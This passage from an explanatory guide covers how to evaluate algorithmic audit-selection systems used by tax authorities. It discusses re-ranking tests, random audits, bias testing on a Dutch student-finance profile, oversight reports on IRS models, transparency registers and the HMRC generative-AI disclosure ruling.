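|---|---|---|
| Rank the same returns under a rival objective | How much the objective determines who gets audited | Which objective is better |
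| Compare the model's choices with a random sample | Whether the model beats chance, and what it overlooks | Income that auditors never find |
| Leave a random group of flagged cases alone | Whether acting on a flag changes anything | Effects on other taxpayers |
| Have two teams examine the same returns | Labels that depend on who did the audit | Mistakes that both teams make |
| Track appeals and reversals | Adjustments that don't stand up | Mistakes that nobody contests |
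| Follow each year's cases until the tax arrives | Tax assessed but never collected | Harm to taxpayers |
| Break results down by income, region and group | Burdens that an average hides | Why the groups differ |
| Compare the headline measure with the tax gap | A measure that improves while compliance doesn't | Recent changes, because the estimates lag |

### Ranking the same returns twice

Re-ranking is the easiest test to run because it needs no new audits. The reviewer changes the target variable, keeps the pool of returns and the number of audits the same, and compares the two lists of returns selected for audit. If 4,700 of 5,000 returns appear on both, the choice of objective hardly matters. If only 1,500 do, each list has 3,500 returns that the other leaves out, and the reviewer should look at who filed them. Elzayn and colleagues ran this kind of test when they simulated rival objectives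 for EITC audits.

The lists can't show which objective is better. To find out, the authority could audit 100 random returns from each set of 3,500. If 30 audits in one set and 45 in the other end in no change, the difference is probably real. A result of 30 and 35 could easily be luck.

Random audits can also reveal errors that the model misses. Suppose the model gives low scores to 900,000 returns, and the authority audits 300 of them at random and finds six errors above $10,000. That suggests about 18,000 such errors among the low-scoring returns, although the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 7,000 to 39,000.

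Reviewers of IRS systems have less random data than they used to. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that the National Research Program's annual sample fell from about 14,200 returns for tax year 2015 to about 4,000 for 2017. AI models have influenced the selection of the whole sample since 2020. For 2021, the IRS drew 1,500 returns by chance from groups covering the whole population and chose the other 2,500 because the models predicted a large change in tax. A reviewer who treated all 4,000 as a random sample would overestimate how common large errors are. The number of EITC returns in the sample also fell from more than 2,500 a year to fewer than 500, which by itself would more than double the margin of error for that group.

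The audit results used as training labels need checking too. In an IRS pilot that GAO describes, two groups of examiners independently decided what to audit on returns with incomes above $30 million. The specialists in very wealthy taxpayers generally picked different issues from the examiners who normally do IRS research audits. A model trained on one group's results would partly learn what that group knows how to look for.

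TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results* (2025) suggests a similar comparison within a single audit. For individual returns selected by DIF, the IRS now uses a model instead of an examiner to mark suspect lines. The model estimates what each line should contain, compares this with what the taxpayer reported, and sends the auditor three issues to look at. TIGTA recommended comparing the model's issues with those that auditors added themselves, and checking which produced tax. If auditors keep finding tax on a line that the model never selects, the model is missing errors there. The comparison works only if auditors have time to look beyond the three issues.

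### Following cases to the end

The reversal rate on appeal can understate how many adjustments are wrong, because taxpayers don't contest every mistake. If they contest 50 of 1,000 adjustments and win 30, the authority could report that only 3 percent were wrong. But if a second auditor re-examines a random sample of 100 of the 950 uncontested cases and finds 12 mistakes, that implies about 114 mistakes among the 950 and raises the estimated error rate to about 14 percent.

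A reviewer should also take all the audits opened in one year and track the tax collected from them for several years. Most of the audit tax collected in a given year comes from earlier audits, so dividing it by that year's assessments mixes two sets of cases.

The tax gap is a poor way to check any one system's performance each year. According to GAO, IRS auditors' findings for 2014 to 2016 imply that individuals under-reported $145 billion of tax a year, and a statistical adjustment for what the auditors missed raises this to $278 billion. The IRS had not analyzed why auditors missed so much, and in 2025 it was working on a new adjustment method. Changing the method could change the estimate far more than an audit program does.

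The share of correct returns in random audits of the same program is a better guide to compliance than the no-change rate. If the no-change rate falls from 30 to 20 percent over three years while random audits find as many errors as before, the system has become better at finding errors but has not reduced them. That is a success if the stated goal was to recover money, but not if it was to improve compliance.

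### Testing for bias when nobody has recorded the groups

Authorities can easily break results down by income or region, since the return contains both. They often hold no data on ethnicity, and European privacy law restricts collecting it. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways around this problem on a profile that the Dutch student-finance agency used from 2012 to 2023 to find people wrongly receiving grants.

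The profile scored more than 350,000 students and gave higher risk scores to those who were younger, took vocational courses or lived near their parents. An earlier audit had used totals from the national statistics office and found that the profile put students with a non-European background at a disadvantage. The office had data on students' migration backgrounds, so it could calculate how often the profile flagged each group without revealing anyone's origin.

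The new test looked for unequal treatment without using those totals:

1. Choose a measure of unequal treatment, in this case the share of students the profile classed as high risk.
2. Set part of the data aside.
3. Treat all the remaining students as one cluster and split it into two clusters of similar students. Then split whichever cluster varies most on the measure, and repeat.
4. Take the cluster with the worst result and use the data set aside to test whether it differs from everyone else by more than chance. The standard has to be stricter when there are many clusters, because one of them may look bad by luck.
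5. Ask people who know the program who is in the cluster and whether there is a good reason for the difference.

In data on almost 299,000 students from 2014 and 2019, the worst cluster contained more students who took vocational courses, lived near their parents and were aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50. The earlier audit had found the same groups at a disadvantage.

This finding is limited because the profile scored students on exactly these three characteristics, so the tool's results partly repeated the profile's own rule. Evidence of the link with migration background still had to come from the statistics office. The method is more useful for a complicated model, where reviewers cannot tell from the formula which groups are affected. Equal flag rates also do not show whether errors are equally common in each group, so a tax reviewer should compare no-change rates as well.

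### When to review and when to stop

A yearly review suits most systems, with a quick check of the main figures every month or quarter. But a model's own results can arrive too late for its first yearly review. TIGTA notes that audits of 2021 individual returns began in October 2022 at the earliest, while the model that recommended issues for them last ran in February 2023, before most of the audits had finished. Until those results arrive, reviewers can use re-ranking and results from the previous year's model.

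Some events should prompt a review before the yearly one is due. The thresholds below are only examples. The authority should set its own before launch, when nobody has a bad result to defend.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A tax law, form or data source changes | Test the model again before its next run |
| The share of flags that prove correct falls 10 points below the pilot's | Open no new cases until someone has explained the fall |
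| One group's no-change rate is twice that of similar taxpayers | Investigate the inputs and labels within a month |
| After two years, flagged taxpayers left alone have paid as much as those the authority acted on | Stop using the flag, or change what happens after it |
| Staff can't reproduce the ranking from the written records | Halt retraining until they can |

The second rule might have limited the damage from HMRC's travel-data checks, where the share of investigated claimants found ineligible fell from 54 percent in the pilot to 38 percent in the rollout. The comparison would have had to use cases at the same stage, because families who reply quickly are more likely to be eligible.

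According to ExecutiveGov, U.S. federal agencies must safely stop using any "high-impact" AI that doesn't meet minimum standards for managing risk. Officially, the term refers to systems that could seriously affect people.

### What official reviewers of the IRS examined

American reviewers have focused on whether anyone could understand and check the systems from their records. In the 2024 study of the AI models that choose returns for the research sample, GAO found that no set of documents held everything an IRS analyst would need to run or update the models. The draft documents described several designs but did not record which options and trade-offs officials had chosen, or how they had set the risk levels that the models use to group returns. The IRS had no plan for evaluating the new method and no performance targets, although it had already stopped using the old one. Officials said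 they considered the work a pilot and had many competing priorities.

The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations. According to GAO, by August 2025 it had completed the three on describing and updating the models. It had written only part of an evaluation plan, and had paused work on a process for validating model updates.

TIGTA's 2025 report came closer to reviewing the objective by examining whether models for individuals, companies and large partnerships achieved their purpose. It found that the IRS couldn't readily show that they did. The IRS had run pilots and tested models on past audits, but only before putting them to use. It had not run a randomized test of the company model before introducing it in March 2021, and four years later the responsible division had no specific data on the resulting audits. The IRS agreed to monitor results, subject to staffing and new Treasury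 guidance. The federal inspectors general's website lists TIGTA's recommendations as open.

In March 2026 GAO found that the IRS's inventory of 126 AI uses had no information on how more than a quarter of them would benefit the agency. A reviewer can't test whether a system works if nobody has written down what it should achieve. The inventory also left out several tools for building criminal cases. The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, and its February 2026 policy had already brought back independent expert review of high-impact systems. But the team that oversees AI governance had lost more than three-quarters of its staff.

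TIGTA's September 2026 report covered five high-impact systems that help select cases. Two had no impact assessments, the other three had assessments written under older rules, and four of the five had no records of data-quality testing. Staff said they had checked the data. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that managers accepted that better records would help but had not made them a priority. ExecutiveGov reports that all five systems drew on a data warehouse whose internal web page advises staff not to use it in place of the original systems for operational decisions. The IRS told TIGTA that it had introduced standard data checks in July.

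Judging by their published findings, none of these four reviews ranked returns under a different objective or worked out who would be audited instead. TIGTA reported in 2025 that one model would find more tax per hour but also raise the no-change rate. It did not ask how much extra tax would justify auditing more compliant people.

In a separate 2024 study of refundable credits, GAO criticized the IRS for not considering bias in the data and assumptions behind its selection software when it regularly reviewed that software. GAO also advised the IRS to calculate several no-change rates, including one that excludes people who never replied, according to Accounting Today's *Enhancing equity in tax audits*. That recommendation would change how the IRS judges success as well as how it keeps records.

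Records are still worth demanding, because the next reviewer can test a written purpose. But a perfectly documented system that checked only for wrongly claimed credits would pass a documentation review and leave the roofer's other $18,000 unexamined.

### What the public registers show

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a record of any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. A record covers the tool's purpose, data and risks, and the role of staff, but a department can withhold details that would help people evade the tool. The Dutch register is similar, and its entry for the VAT refund model is detailed enough for a reader to see that the score leaves out the burden on businesses.

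American inventories are less useful for this purpose. The Treasury's January 2026 list included 61 IRS uses of AI, according to FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*, while the agency's internal inventory had 225 the month before. FedScoop identified only two tools on the public list that are in use and help fight fraud. *IRS Use of Artificial Intelligence and Data Analytics to Modernize Operations* (2026), from the Texas accountants' association TXCPA, accepts some secrecy for law enforcement but objects to a blanket rule of secrecy. Outsiders learn more about particular systems by requesting contracts. According to Money, one such request revealed that the IRS had paid the software company Palantir $1.8 million to test three models for selecting cases.

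The EU's 2024 AI Act does little to open audit selection to scrutiny. Its strictest duties apply to listed high-risk uses, which include deciding who receives essential public benefits but not choosing ordinary tax returns to audit. Recital 59 adds that systems meant for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement. An administration that pays childcare benefit and collects VAT could therefore face strict duties for its benefit model and few for its VAT model. Holstege and colleagues describe even the high-risk duties as mostly self-regulatory. Data-protection and discrimination law apply to both models, and the Dutch tax administration was fined for breaking data-protection law in its handling of childcare benefit.

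### The British ruling on research credits

In December 2023 Thomas Elsbury, whose firm advises on tax relief for research and development, asked HMRC whether and how its research-credit team used generative AI. He suspected that officers were using it to write letters, partly because some did not fit the facts of the claim and partly because of American spellings and dashes, which are weak evidence.

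HMRC first replied that it held the information but would not release it. In September 2024 it refused to confirm or deny that it held the information. It argued that details of its methods would show people where it was concentrating its resources and help them evade its checks. The Information Commissioner, who enforces the UK's freedom-of-information law, sided with HMRC.

The First-tier Tribunal overturned that decision in August 2025, in *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner*. It gave HMRC 35 working days to say whether it held each item, and then either supply it or formally refuse with reasons. The tribunal was concerned that secrecy could damage trust and deter genuine claimants, according to Ropes & Gray's *When Tax Meets Automation*.

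Some lawyers described the ruling more broadly. Craggs (2025) wrote in *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims* that HMRC had to disclose whether and when it used AI in deciding to reject claims. But the order allowed HMRC to confirm that it held the information and still withhold the contents. The case also concerned generative AI, not the scores that select returns. According to ICO's *HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC)* (2026), in July 2026 the Commissioner let HMRC withhold other information about research-credit claims because releasing it could harm tax collection, although HMRC had breached the rules on refusal notices.

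### Secrecy and scrutiny

The IRS keeps its selection criteria private so that dishonest filers can't use them to avoid detection, according to PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk* (2026). This concern is reasonable because people adapt to rules they know, but secrecy also hides mistakes. Even though the Dutch student profile used only three facts about each person, its discriminatory effect went unnoticed for more than ten years.

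British law has a sensible test for deciding what to publish. An authority that wants to withhold information must show that releasing it would cause, or be likely to cause, real harm to an interest such as tax collection. Even then, it can withhold the information only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

The test has different results for different inputs to the student profile. Students can't change their age to avoid a check, so publishing that input would have done little harm. A dishonest student could register at an address farther from their parents, so the agency had more reason to keep the distance cutoff secret. Similarly, a tax authority can usually reveal that it ranks returns by expected tax, but not that repairs above 40 percent of rent trigger an audit. Revealing the objective has a drawback, since a person planning a $300 error learns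 that an audit is unlikely, but random audits preserve some risk of being checked.

Between full publication and full secrecy, an authority has several options:

- It can open the system to a confidential reviewer. TIGTA saw how the IRS's models worked and removed the sensitive details from its published report. Readers then have to trust that the reviewer asked the right questions.
- A court or tribunal can read the evidence in private and publish its gist, as happened with part of HMRC's case against Elsbury.
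- Vetted researchers can work with tax records under confidentiality rules, as Elzayn and colleagues did.
- An outside reviewer can submit invented returns and see how they rank. The authority would need to limit the number, since enough answers would reveal the formula.
- The authority can publish a formula some years after retiring it, unless the replacement is too similar.

Confidential access is the most promising of these for testing an objective, because the reviewer can rank real returns twice and publish only the totals. The authority should publish its goal, target variable and results by group in any case, so outsiders can judge whether the reviewer tested what matters.

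### Questions for an adviser whose client is selected

An authority will rarely disclose a client's risk score, but an adviser can learn a good deal without it:

- Did the authority choose the return by chance, by a score, because of a mismatch with other records or through somebody else's audit? A random audit implies no suspicion, and a mismatch may have a simple explanation.
- Which items does the authority question, and which records contradict them? The adviser should ask for copies, because the records may be out of date or concern another person.
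- Is the authority holding a refund or benefit, and what evidence would release it?
- Has a person read the return, and can that person drop the case?
- How will the authority record the case if the client doesn't reply in time?
- If the audit shows that the client paid too much, will the authority correct that too?
- Who hears an appeal, and what is the deadline?
- Does a public register describe the system, and does its description fit what happened?

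A firm with many clients can also look for patterns. If the authority questions the same deduction for 20 clients and 18 of the audits end in no change, the firm has evidence about the rule without seeing its formula. The firm's clients may be more careful than most taxpayers, so the pattern doesn't prove the rule is bad. But an ombudsman or official auditor could ask the authority for the no-change rate across all returns flagged for that deduction.
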